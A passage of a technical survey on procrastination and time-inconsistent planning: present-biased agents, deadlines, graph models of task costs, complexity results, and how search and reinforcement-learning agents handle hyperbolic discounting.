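*Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2021) proves a similar result for a job whose cost changes randomly over time. In its model, the "present" lasts for a random length of time, and the agent discounts all rewards after it by an extra factor β. In the limit as the present becomes vanishingly short, a naive agent without a deadline never completes the job unless its cost falls to zero. With a deadline, the agent waits until the last possible moment and then does the job only if the cost isn't too high.

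Changing costs also give time-consistent agents a reason to wait, because the cost may fall. Hyndman and Bisin find that without a deadline, an exponential discounter works as soon as the cost falls below a fixed threshold, and that with a deadline, this threshold rises as the deadline approaches. Some late work in their model is therefore sensible, unlike late work in the nine-day task, where the cost never changes.

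An earlier deadline would help the naive agent, which would get 3.4 with two useful days instead of 2.7 with nine. But it wouldn't ask for one, because it already expects to work on day 2. Hyndman and Bisin also conclude that naive agents never set themselves a binding deadline, but in their simulations sophisticated agents often do. With eight useful days, the sophisticated agent in the toy task would choose a deadline on day 2. It would then work on day 2, which it values at 0.547, instead of on day 1, which it values at 0.500. With nine useful days, it already expects to work on day 2, so it doesn't need a new deadline.

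### The cost of waiting

The small penalty ε for waiting makes day 1 the best day for an undiscounted agent to work. If ε were 0, that agent would get the same total by working on any of the nine days, so finishing on day 9 would not show that anything had gone wrong. The naive agent waits until day 9 with or without the penalty.

Increasing the waiting cost, ε, can stop the naive agent from ever doing the task. If ε is below 0.1875, the agent works on day 9. If ε is between 0.1875 and about 0.333, it still waits on day 1, but by day 9 the reward has shrunk so much that it never works. It starts on day 1 only if ε is above about 0.333. A designer who raised ε from 0.1 to 0.25 to discourage delay would therefore cause an agent that had finished late to not finish at all.

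This happens because the agent receives the penalty for waiting only when it receives the reward. On day 1, the extra 0.1 penalty for working on day 2 is two steps away, so it has a weight of 1/5 and counts as only 0.02. If the agent instead lost the 0.1 immediately on each day it waited, waiting on day 1 would be worth 0.467 and working would be worth 0.500. The naive agent would then work on day 1, even though the penalty for each day of waiting would be the same size.

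If the immediate charge were 0.05, the agent would again wait until the last useful day. It would do so however late the deadline was, because the charge would no longer reduce the reward. The same total penalty can therefore prevent procrastination or fail to, depending on the day the agent incurs it.

### The gap between effort and reward

The effort also has to come before the reward. If both came on the same day, the naive agent would value working on day 1 at 3.5 and working on day 2 at 3.4/3, or about 1.13, so it would work immediately. With a gap of one step, it leaves the job until day 9. With a gap of two steps, working on day 1 is worth −0.1 and working on day 2 is worth 0.295. The agent plans to work but never does, because working immediately has a negative value every day.

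In *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) say the crucial feature of an environment that produces procrastination is that costs are immediate and benefits are delayed. Their agents have unlimited time, and a completed project brings benefits forever. A time-consistent agent starts at once if the project is worth doing and otherwise never starts. Sophisticated agents may delay briefly, but naive agents can keep planning to work soon and never do it.

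The losses in such a model can be much larger than the effort. Take a naive agent with β = ½ and δ = 0.99, and a job that takes 2 units of effort and then yields 1 unit of benefit every day forever. Doing the job today is worth −2 + ½ × 99 = 47.5. Doing it tomorrow is worth 0.495 × (99 − 2), or about 48.0. The agent therefore waits, and because it faces the same choice every day, it never gets any of the benefits. With a deadline, the agent would do the job on the last day, when the choice would be between 47.5 and nothing.

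The agent in this example puts off any effort greater than about 0.98, so dividing the job can also help. O'Donoghue and Rabin study projects with two stages that pay nothing until both are complete. Suppose the total effort is 1.8:

| Effort in stage 1 | Effort in stage 2 | What the naive agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Completes both stages |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | Never starts |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | Completes stage 1 but never stage 2 |

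The last division is the worst, because the agent does the work of the first stage and gets nothing for it. An equal division generally works best, because it makes the hardest stage as easy as possible. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a naive agent that can divide the work itself tends to leave as much effort as possible until the second stage. If a project takes 12 hours and the agent can work at most 8 hours a day, it tends to do 4 hours on the first day and leave 8 for the second, which makes it more likely to abandon the project after the first day.

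### A narrow range of rewards

For a naive agent to work at the last minute, the reward must be small enough that it waits on day 1 and large enough that it still works on the last useful day. If there are N useful days, R must satisfy both conditions:

w(1+k) + (N−1)ε < R < w(1+2k) − ε(1+k)/k

In the nine-day example, the naive agent works at the last minute only if the reward R is between 3.8 and 4.85. At 3.5 it never works, and at 5 it works on day 1. If k is 1 or less, no reward produces last-minute work in this task.

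The textbook's code for inferring an agent's preferences uses eight possible rewards, from 0.5 to 8, and five values of the discount rate k, from 0 to 4. Without noise, the naive agent works on day 1 in 24 of the 40 combinations, never works in 12 and works at the last minute in only 4. Three of those four have k = 4, which makes a reward one day away lose 80% of its value. Picking the numbers at random would therefore usually produce a task that the naive agent doesn't leave until the end.

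The range also narrows as the deadline moves further away. The textbook says that a naive agent will delay every day until the deadline, even one thirty days away. With k = 2 and a waiting cost of 0.1, no reward produces that behavior once there are 20 or more useful days. With thirty useful days, the waiting cost would have to be below about 0.066 for any reward to produce it.

The upper limit on R depends on the shape of the discount function. With present bias, the extra discounting applies only to the first step, so if δ = 1, a naive agent waits whenever w(1−β) > βε, regardless of the reward. An agent with β = 1/3 gives tomorrow's reward the same weight as the hyperbolic agent with k = 2. In the nine-day task, the present-biased agent works on day 9 for any reward above 3.8, even 100. The hyperbolic agent would start immediately for a reward of 100, because it still discounts noticeably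 between tomorrow and the day after.

Noise also makes last-minute work less reliable. On day 1, the naive agent prefers waiting by only 0.047 if it expects to make no errors later. It waits about 99% of the time with α = 100, but only about 61% with α = 10. To reach day 9 it must also wait on each of the next seven days, which happens in fewer than 7% of runs with α = 10. As on the shop map, larger payoffs would offset the noise if w, ε and R all grew in the same proportion. Changing the length of a step is less neutral because it changes the delays.

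## What can be proved when tasks are written as graphs?

The shop map and the nine-day task each needed a separate calculation, and the results hold only for tasks with the same structure. In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2018) write such tasks as graphs, which lets them prove statements about all possible tasks.

In this model, a task is a directed graph, a set of nodes connected by one-way edges. Each node is a state of progress, and each edge is an action with a cost. The agent travels from a start node to a goal node and can never return to a node it has left. A grid with a time budget fits this form if each node represents a cell and the number of steps remaining.

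At node v, the agent gives each possible next node w the value

b · c(v, w) + d(w)

where c(v, w) is the cost of the edge to w, d(w) is the true cost of the cheapest path from w to the goal, and b is greater than 1. The agent moves to the node with the lowest value and then calculates again. This is present bias with δ = 1 and b = 1/β, because inflating the present by b produces the same ranking as shrinking the future by β. The agent is naive, since d(w) assumes that its later selves will take the cheapest path.

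### Akerlof's parcel

Akerlof's unsent parcel shows how the model works. Suppose sending it costs c in effort, and each day up to and including the day of sending adds 1 to the cost. On day t, sending the parcel today seems to cost bc + t, and sending it tomorrow seems to cost c + t + 1. So the agent waits whenever (b−1)c > 1.

With c = 4 and b = 1.5, the left-hand side is 2, so the agent waits every day. If the deadline is day 10, it sends the parcel that day at a total cost of 4 + 10 = 14, compared with 5 if it had sent it on day 1.

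The graph has a node for each of the ten days and one for the goal. Each day has an edge of cost 4 to the goal, and each day except the last also has an edge of cost 1 to the next day. The graph omits the first day's charge, which the agent incurs whatever it does. The bias now multiplies the cost of waiting as well, so the condition becomes (b−1)c > b. The outcome is still the same for these numbers. Sending the parcel seems to cost 6 and waiting 5.5, so the agent waits until day 10.

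### Starting a project and abandoning it

Kleinberg and Oren model abandonment by placing a reward at the goal and letting the agent stop whenever the remaining cost seems larger than the reward. A path of three nodes is enough to make an agent start and then quit. Suppose the first edge costs 1, the second costs 4, the reward is 7 and b = 2. At the start, the project seems to cost 2 × 1 + 4 = 6, so the agent begins. At the middle node, the remaining edge seems to cost 2 × 4 = 8, so the agent stops, having incurred a cost of 1 and received no reward. A time-consistent agent would finish and gain 2.

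Kleinberg and Oren also describe a student on a three-week course who must complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. The reward for completing the course is 16, and b = 2. The table shows how her main options look as the course goes on.

| Projects in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | True cost | Seen in week 1 | Seen in week 2 | Seen in week 3 |
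|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 18 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 9 | 13 | | |

In week 1, she plans to do one project in week 2 and the other in week 3. In week 2, leaving both projects until week 3 seems like less effort, so she does nothing. In week 3, the effort of doing both seems to be 18, which is more than the reward, so she drops the course.

The instructor can prevent this by setting a deadline for the first project, which deletes the node for having completed no projects after two weeks. The student's best option in week 2 then seems to cost 12, so she does one project that week and the other in week 3. With the deadline, a reward of 12 would be enough, instead of the 18 needed without it.

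A deadline can make an agent finish a task it would otherwise abandon, if the deadline comes early enough. In *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Albers and Kraft (2016) describe a girl whose family will pay her 1 euro to wash a car that gets dirtier every day. Washing it on day i costs her i/50 euros and waiting is free, but immediate costs seem three times as large to her (b = 3). She puts the job off every day and gives up on day 50. A deadline on day 16 makes her wash the car, because the job then seems to cost 0.96 euros. A deadline on day 17 would fail, because the job would seem to cost 1.02 euros. Without a deadline, she always prefers to wait until the last day, so if the family allowed 100 days, the reward would have to be at least 6 euros.

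Removing options can also make a naive agent fail. Kleinberg and Oren describe a type of graph in which the agent needs an option it never uses. For example, let b = 2, the reward be 16 and the first step cost 3. After that step, the agent can finish by route B, whose two steps cost 8 and 1, or by route C, whose two steps cost 4 and 7.

- At the start, B seems to cost 6 + 9 = 15 in total and C seems to cost 6 + 11 = 17. The agent begins, planning to take B.
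- After the first step, B seems to cost 17 and C seems to cost 15. The agent switches to C and finishes.

The agent would never start if the designer deleted B, and would start and then stop if the designer deleted C. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist and ends up a contented amateur.

### How large the waste can become

Kleinberg and Oren measure waste by the cost ratio, the cost of the agent's path divided by the cost of the cheapest path. For the parcel, it is 14/5 = 2.8. The ratio can be much higher when waiting makes the job harder. Suppose waiting costs nothing but the cost of the job is multiplied by μ every day. If μ is less than b, doing the job tomorrow always seems less costly than doing it today, so a naive agent waits until the last day. With ten days, the cost ratio is μ⁹. The table compares this task with the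 parcel.

| Ten-day task | b = 1.2 | b = 1.5 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel, c = 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Cost grows by 10% a day | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost grows by 40% a day | 1 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Cost grows by 90% a day | 1 | 1 | 323 |

The cost an agent incurs therefore depends on both the graph and the agent. The agent with b = 1.5 incurs only the minimum cost in the last task, because waiting would add so much cost that it acts on the first day. An agent with a weaker bias, b = 1.2, incurs more than twice the minimum when the cost grows by 10% a day. Comparing cost ratios from different graphs therefore doesn't show which agent is more biased.

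The size of the bias, b, limits how bad the result can be. At any node, the lowest-cost path seems to the agent to cost at most b times its true cost, so the path it chooses never seems to cost more than that. The lowest remaining cost can therefore grow by a factor of at most b per step. From this, Kleinberg and Oren conclude that the cost ratio on a graph with n nodes is at most bⁿ⁻². For an agent with b = 1.5 and ten days, the limit is 1.5⁹, or about 38.

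They also prove that if a graph's cost ratio grows exponentially with the number of nodes, the graph must contain a large version of the parcel problem. This version is a fan, a row of nodes that all connect to one further node. In the parcel graph, the days form the row and the goal is the further node. The larger graph contains the fan as a minor, meaning that one can produce the fan by deleting parts of the graph and merging connected groups of nodes. The fan's size is a fixed share of the whole graph.

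Suppose the minimum cost of reaching the goal from the start is 1. For the agent to incur an enormous total cost, the minimum remaining cost must rise past b, then b², then b³ and so on along its route. For each of these levels, the proof uses the last node on the route where the minimum remaining cost is at or below that level. The lowest-cost path from that node to the goal cannot pass through a later node with a higher remaining cost on the rising part of the route, and it cannot return to an earlier node because the graph has no cycles. Each chosen node therefore has a path to the goal that avoids the other chosen nodes, and together these nodes and paths form a fan.

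*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) made the result exact. If a graph contains no fan with k nodes in its row, its cost ratio is at most bᵏ⁻², and some graphs reach this limit. A fan is necessary for large waste but doesn't guarantee it. All four tasks in the table contain the same fan, yet the agent wastes nothing in four of the twelve cases.

### Agents that foresee their bias

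A sophisticated agent replaces d(w) with the cost it will actually incur from w, which it finds by working backwards from the goal. In the parcel graph with b = 1.5, it would send the parcel on day 10, so it would wait on day 9. On day 8, sending seems to cost 6 and waiting until day 10 seems to cost 6.5, so it would send. Its choices keep alternating back to day 1, as they did in part of the nine-day task. The agent therefore waits once and sends the parcel on day 2, for a total cost of 6 instead of the naive agent's 14.

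Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than b times the minimum, however large the graph is. The proof works backwards from the goal, where the claim holds because no cost remains. Suppose the claim holds for all later nodes. If the agent took the first edge of a minimum-cost path, the rest of its route would cost at most b times the minimum from there. Even with that first edge inflated by b, this option seems to cost at most b times the minimum for the whole path. The agent chooses an option that seems to cost no more than this, and the true cost of that option is no higher than it seems.

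This guarantee holds only if the agent does not underestimate its bias. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a partially naive agent can still have an exponential cost ratio. An agent that overestimates its bias as b′ has a cost ratio of at most b′.

On some graphs, a sophisticated agent does worse than a naive one. In a version of an example by Kleinberg and colleagues, b = 2 and there are two routes:

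- Route A costs 10 immediately. At the next node, the agent can finish for 1, or wait for free and finish for 1.9.
- Route B costs nothing immediately and 21.8 later.

To the naive agent, route A seems to cost 20 + 1 = 21, so it takes A. It then puts off the last part, and its actual total cost is 11.9. The sophisticated agent knows it would put off the last part, so A seems to cost 21.9. It chooses B instead, and its actual total cost is 21.8.

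The guarantees reverse when the edges carry rewards instead of costs. A naive agent then always collects at least 1/b of the best possible total, but a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share. O'Donoghue and Rabin's film coupon, which the sophisticated agent used on the worst film, is a small example.

A sophisticated agent never starts a project that it will abandon, but a larger reward can stop it from starting. For example, in one graph in the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues, with b = 2, the first step costs 3, and the agent can then either finish at a cost of 3 or wait at no cost and finish at a cost of 5.

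| Reward | What the agent foresees after the first step | Apparent cost at the start | Does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | It will finish for 3, because after waiting it would give up | 6 + 3 = 9 | Yes |
| 10 | It will wait and then finish for 5 | 6 + 5 = 11 | No |
| 11 | It will wait and then finish for 5 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Yes |

The reward of 10 is just large enough to make the delay that takes more effort workable, which deters the agent from starting. Kleinberg and colleagues construct graphs in which the agent's willingness to start switches on and off exponentially many times as the reward increases. If a sophisticated agent refuses a task at one reward, a tester cannot assume that it would refuse at every lower reward.

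### A bias that changes from day to day

A naive agent with a constant bias does the ten-day jobs above on either the first day or the last. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) makes this less extreme by drawing a new value of b at random each day, while keeping the agent naive. The paper's procrastination ratio is the agent's average cost divided by the lowest cost of any path.

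In one of their examples, b is 1 with probability 1/3 and 3 with probability 2/3 each day, and the cost of a student's homework doubles daily. The student does it on the first day when b is 1. With ten days available, the student finishes within three days about 70% of the time, but the average cost is still 25.6 times the minimum. More than half of that average comes from the 2.6% of cases in which the student waits until day 10, when the cost is 512. A tester who ran the task only 20 times would probably see no such case and badly underestimate the average.

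For the parcel with c = 4, the same random bias leads to an average cost of about 6.9, compared with 14 for an agent whose b is always 3. Because waiting doesn't make the parcel harder to send, an occasional unbiased day prevents most of the extra cost.

Gravin and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of b, one of the worst possible graphs has a simple form. Each day, the agent can wait at no cost or finish at a cost that never falls from one day to the next. The proof uses the result from pricing theory that a seller facing a buyer with a random valuation can do no better than set a single price. An agent with a random bias chooses between edges the way such a buyer chooses from a menu of offers, and this graph likewise needs only one costly edge per day.

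If waiting multiplies the cost by x, the agent waits only when b is above x, so each day multiplies the average remaining cost by x times the probability that b is above x. The largest value this product can take is z. Over n days, the procrastination ratio on this graph is at most 1 + z + z² + … + zⁿ⁻¹.

| Daily distribution of b | z | Worst procrastination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 (lower values count as 1) | 0.507 | At most 2.03 |
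| Uniform from 1 to 2 | 1 | At most n |
| Uniform from 1 to 3 | 1.125 | Grows like 1.125ⁿ |

The structure of the graph can also limit the ratio. If the lowest remaining cost never rises above its initial level, the ratio is at most n for any distribution, because no single step can cost more than the original minimum. If the lowest remaining cost never rises from one step to the next, and b is close to 1 often enough, the ratio stays below a constant regardless of the number of days. In the parcel example, the remaining cost never rises between steps, but an agent with a constant bias can still waste an amount that grows steadily with the number of days.

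### How hard it is to keep an agent going

A program can easily calculate the reward that a given graph requires. It follows the agent's route, notes how much effort the remaining path seems to require at each node, and takes the highest value. Choosing which parts of the graph to delete is much harder. Albers and Kraft, and independently Tang and colleagues, proved that deciding whether any set of deletions will make a naive agent finish for a fixed reward is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in time polynomial in the size of the graph, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

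Approximate answers are hard to find as well. Albers and Kraft show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of √n/4 of the smallest sufficient reward. Their own algorithm guarantees a factor of 1 + √n and leaves the agent just one path. Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-inconsistent Planning: Simple Motivation Is Hard to Find*, prove that the problem is NP-complete even if at most one node in the remaining graph may offer a choice.

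Part of the difficulty is that a naive agent may need options it won't use, as in the violin example. A sophisticated agent doesn't need them, because it would follow any path it takes in a larger graph even if that path were the only one available. Kleinberg and colleagues can therefore find the smallest sufficient reward and the best deletions for such an agent in polynomial time.

Placing rewards along the way is also NP-hard, and it can let the designer exploit the agent. In another example by Albers and Kraft, with b = 3, a family offers a girl 10 euros for washing the car, which costs her 1, and then cleaning her room, which costs her 6. At the start, the work seems to cost 3 + 6 = 9, so she washes the car. Cleaning the room then seems to cost 18, so she stops, and the family gets a clean car without paying her. Albers and Kraft prove that even deciding whether a designer can get an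 agent to the goal without paying anything is NP-complete.

In the latest work, *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) ask how few edges a designer must delete or add to get an agent to complete particular tasks along the way. In their example, an engineer with b = 2 and a reward of 36 skips a thorough evaluation because that route seems to cost 40 and a shortcut seems to cost 32. If his manager blocks the shortcut, he chooses a third route, which seems to cost 36 and also avoids the evaluation. The manager then adds a low-cost link from the first stop on that route to the evaluation route. When the engineer reaches that stop, switching to the evaluation route seems to cost 22 and continuing with his original plan 24, so he switches and does the evaluation.

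Belova and colleagues prove that finding the smallest number of changes is NP-hard even on graphs with a treewidth of 2. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has a treewidth of 1. They also give a method that is practical when the treewidth is small and the paths to the goal have few different total costs. Restricting the costs of individual edges isn't enough in general. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, cites a proof by Oren and Soker that forcing an agent along a chosen path by deletions is NP-complete even with only two different edge costs.

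These results matter less for toy environments, because they describe how the amount of computation grows with the size of the graph. The ten-day parcel graph has only 19 edges, so a computer can check all 524,288 possible sets of edges to delete.

### Choosing a graph for a test

A designer who wants to make a bias as visible as possible can use a fan in which the cost of the job grows each day by a factor of slightly less than b. But b is usually what the designer wants to find out, and a constant growth rate only shows whether b is above or below that rate. Kleinberg and Oren prove that, across all possible biases, naive agents take at most about n² different routes through a graph with n nodes. As the bias weakens, each change of route rules out at least one edge for good, so there can't be more changes than edges. Naive agents take only two different routes through the parcel graph,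 far below this limit.

A fan can distinguish more agents if its growth rate increases. Suppose waiting takes no effort and the job takes 100, 110, 143, 229 and 458 units of effort on five successive days. The effort rises by 10%, then 30%, 60% and 100%. A naive agent waits until the next increase is too large for its bias b, so the day it acts places b between two known values.

| b | Naive agent acts on | Sophisticated agent acts on |
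|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| 1.2 | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| 1.4 | Day 3 | Day 1 |
| 1.5 | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| 1.7 | Day 4 | Day 2 |
| 2.2 | Day 5 | Day 3 |

A sophisticated agent that acts later doesn't always have a stronger bias. The agent with b = 1.4 acts on day 1 because it knows it would wait again on day 2, while the agent with b = 1.2 waits because it knows it will act on day 2. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a different graph, where agents with b = 1 and b = 10 take the same route and an agent with b = 2 takes another.

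An agent that acts on day 3 could therefore be naive with b = 1.4 or sophisticated with b = 2.2. To distinguish them, the designer could offer a binding commitment on day 1 to do the job on day 2. The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 33 later for this, because it expects the job to require 143 without the commitment and 110 with it. The naive agent, like the naive student, would give up nothing.

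## Do search and learning agents also put things off?

The agents described so far calculate the exact value of every option. That takes too long in most larger problems, so programs estimate the values. A search program simulates possible futures before each move, and a learning program acts many times and records what follows. Both can change a plan because an estimate was wrong, even if their discount function would never reverse the ranking of two options.

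### A search program that always plans to leave next

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested whether a search agent keeps to its plans under different discount functions. The agent has an exact model of its environment, so new information can't explain a change of plan.

The environment is a chain of states. At every step the agent chooses between two actions:

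- Action 0 pays 4 immediately and returns the agent to the start of the chain.
- Action 1 moves the agent one state along the chain. It pays nothing, except that the sixth such move in a row pays 1,000.

Over 200 steps, an agent that always takes action 0 earns 792, and one that always takes action 1 earns 33,000.

The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search. In most of the runs it simulates 10,000 futures before each action, looks ten steps ahead and stores the results as a tree of action sequences. At each point in the tree, it next tries the action with the highest score:

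estimated value / (steps ahead × range of rewards) + C · √(log N / n)

Here N is the number of times the search has visited that point, and n is the number of times it has tried the action there. The second term favors actions the search has rarely tried, and C (0.01 in most runs) controls how strongly.

The agent's plan is the best path through the finished tree. Lamont and colleagues recorded it as a string of digits and counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the action planned one step earlier. They ignored older plans because the search is unreliable near the end of its range.

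They tried three discount functions. In the table, d is the distance to a reward, t is the time of that reward measured from the start of the run, and κ is the same as k in the earlier formulas.

| Weight | Values tested | What the agent did | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (exponential), γᵈ | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | Small reward up to 0.4, erratic at 0.5, large reward from 0.6 | 0 |
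| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+κd) | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | Small reward up to 1.8, large reward above 1.8 | 200 at κ = 1.8, otherwise 0 |
| Power, 1/t^1.01 | One | Small reward for about 100 steps, then a mixture, then only the large reward | 0 |

At κ = 1.8, the agent's plan at every step was 0111111000: take the small reward once more, then make the six moves to the large one. Because it replanned after each action, it kept taking the small reward and never left. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination.

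The agent earned 792, the same as an agent that never intended to leave. Its actions alone showed it taking the small reward again and again, with no sign of a broken plan. The experimenters could detect the procrastination only because they could read the plan from the search tree.

None of the other ten values of κ produced any inconsistent actions, which Lamont and colleagues found somewhat surprising. But a discount function can permit reversals without causing them in every environment. The naive agent in the nine-day task also procrastinated only within a narrow range of rewards and discount rates.

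### Checking the result against exact values

Lamont and colleagues attribute several details to the search settings. The last three zeros in 0111111000 appear because ten steps are too few to reach a second large reward. They suggest that the agent wavered at γ = 0.5 because the two policies had similar values and the search was inaccurate. Power discounting needed 100,000 simulations, a range of seven steps and a smaller C. By step 100 its weights are about 1/105 of their initial size, so the estimated values become tiny while the exploration term stays the same. They warn that later versions of their code may need different settings to reproduce the hyperbolic result.

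The environment is small enough to calculate what a planner without search errors would do. The table gives the value of each plan at the start of the chain, using the published rewards, the hyperbolic formula and a range of ten steps.

| Plan | κ = 1.8 | κ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 101.1 | 22.0 |
| Leave one step later | 89.5 | 22.3 |
| Leave two steps later | 79.5 | 20.1 |
| Never leave | 8.9 | 5.2 |

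At κ = 1.8, an exact planner would leave immediately. At κ = 9, or any κ above about 8.1, it would make the plan 0111111000 at every step and stay forever. The formula therefore produces this kind of procrastination, but not at the value of κ where it appeared in the experiment.

The agent also became more patient as κ rose, although a larger κ should make it less patient. It took the small reward at low values of κ and the large one at high values. Search errors could explain why it sometimes missed the large reward, since a simulation that picks actions at random makes all six moves needed to reach it only once in 64 attempts. But they don't readily explain why patience increased with κ, so the program may not have applied the formula as printed.

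The power result has a similar problem. At step 1, the large reward is six steps into the run, and its weighted value is about 164, compared with 4 for the small reward. An exact planner would therefore go for the large reward from the start, not after 100 steps. The experiment clearly shows what procrastination looks like inside a planner but is weak evidence about which discount rates cause it.

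### Weights that belong to dates

Power discounting never reverses a ranking, even though it is not exponential, because its weights depend on a reward's calendar date rather than on how far away the reward is.

The choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31 shows the difference. Suppose a reward on day t has the weight 1/t, which is almost the function in the experiment. On day 1, the agent values the offers at 100/30 = 3.33 and 110/31 = 3.55, so it plans to wait. On day 30, the weights are still 1/30 and 1/31, so it waits as planned. A hyperbolic agent would on that day give the $100 its full weight and halve the $110, so it would take the $100.

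The agent with calendar weights can still be impatient. Offered $100 on day 1 or $110 on day 2, it takes the $100, because the weighted values are 100 and 55. It becomes more patient as the days pass, and from day 11 it will always wait one day for the extra $10. But on day 1 it could have predicted all of these choices and would have agreed with them.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove exactly which discount weights make an agent time-consistent. They let the agent use a different list of weights at every age. The agent is time-consistent in all environments if and only if each later list is a rescaled copy of the first, for the dates that remain. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. But if the ratio between two weights changes with age, one can choose two rewards that the younger and older agents rank in opposite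 orders.

By the same theorem, exponential discounting is the only consistent choice if the weights depend only on distance. Moving forward one step must multiply all the weights by the same factor, so each weight must be a fixed multiple of the one before it. Strotz had already proved this for continuous time.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that the loss from almost consistent weights is limited. The agent's loss, measured by its first list of weights, is at most roughly the sum of all the changes between one list and the next. Rounding errors in exponential weights are therefore harmless. But small changes can add up over a long life, and they construct an environment in which the loss comes close to the limit.

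### Delay without any discounting

An agent can put something off forever without discounting. Suppose a prize is worth t if the agent collects it at step t, and a myopic agent compares collecting it now with collecting it at each of the next three steps. At step 1, the best option it can see is to collect 4 at step 4, so it waits. At step 4, it can see that the prize will be worth 7 at step 7, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting in this way without ever collecting the prize.

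Whether endless waiting is a mistake depends on the agent. An agent that lived forever and didn't discount would have no best date for cashing the prize, because a later one would always be better. An exponential discounter does have a best date. With γ = 0.85, it plans at step 1 to cash the prize at step 6, and it does so.

Lattimore and Hutter use a version in which the prize grows from ½ to ⅔ to ¾ and so on, never reaching 1. Their myopic agent sees only the current step and the next one, so it always plans to take the prize one step later and receives nothing. They describe this as an example of the worst behavior that time inconsistency can cause. They add that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth in the same way and rarely have serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards that grow like this.

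The myopic agent gives full weight to everything within its range and none to anything beyond it. The range moves forward with the agent, so a reward that had no weight at step 1 has full weight at step 4. If the range ended at a fixed step instead, the agent would be time-consistent. For example, an agent that cared only about steps 1 to 10 would plan to cash the prize at step 10 and keep to that plan.

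The textbook by Evans and his co-authors discusses myopic agents in its chapter on bounded agents. Like naive hyperbolic agents, myopic agents have a false model of their later selves. At step 1, the myopic agent expects to cash the prize at step 4 because it doesn't realize that its later self will see as far as step 7. The naive hyperbolic agent on the shop map is wrong about how much nearby rewards will count to its later self. The two agents can therefore behave differently in the same task. In the nine-day task, a myopic agent that can see both the effort and the reward works on day 1.

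*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This explanation fits both of these agents, but not sophisticated ones.

A sophisticated version of Lattimore and Hutter's myopic agent does take the prize. It waits if it expects to take the prize at the next step, and takes the prize now if it expects to wait. Two patterns of behavior are consistent with this rule. The agent would take the prize at any odd step in the first, and at any even step in the second. The first self prefers the second pattern, which yields ⅔ at step 2 instead of ½ at step 1. Correct foresight alone doesn't determine which pattern the agent follows, and Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

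Lamont and colleagues' search program also always looks ten steps ahead, so its range moves as it does. With γ = 1, leaving immediately gives 1,000 plus four small rewards, or 1,016. Taking up to four small rewards before leaving gives the same total, so an exact planner would have no reason to leave now instead of later. The program did leave. But if the small reward had declined even slightly from step to step, an exact planner would at every step have planned to collect four of them before leaving, and so would never have left.

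### Learning hyperbolic values

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience how much reward tends to follow each action. Most methods calculate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This shortcut works because each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Hyperbolic weights shrink by a different proportion at each step, so no single value of γ can reproduce them.

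In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) avoid the problem by combining many exponentially discounted values. If the discount factor γ ranges evenly from 0 to 1, the average of γ is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and the average of γᵈ is 1/(1+d), the hyperbolic weight for k = 1. Their program learns a separate value for each of several discount factors and adds these values with suitable weights. They credit Kurth-Nelson and Redish with an earlier model in which many exponential agents vote on each action and together choose almost hyperbolically.

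Pathworld, a small test environment, offers several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The learned hyperbolic values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single discount factor tested. But the program chooses a path once and follows it to the end, so it cannot abandon a plan.

Fedus and colleagues also tested the method on Atari video games, where it beat Rainbow, a strong standard program, in 14 of 19 games. A second version learned the same set of values but chose its actions using ordinary exponentially discounted values, and did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several time scales rather than from acting hyperbolically.

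### Two meanings of preference reversal

Later researchers objected that this program cannot reproduce preference reversals. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that the program's policy is static, meaning that it always chooses the same way in the same state. Their method makes values depend on time as well as state. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, add that the static policy's objective resets at every step.

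An agent can break a plan because it resets its delays. If the state includes the number of days until each payment, an agent that resets can choose the $110 a month ahead and then switch to the $100 on day 30. The alternative method counts all delays from the start of the episode. With k = 1, the weights for days 30 and 31 are then 1/31 and 1/32 throughout the episode, so the agent still prefers the $110 on day 30. This agent is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

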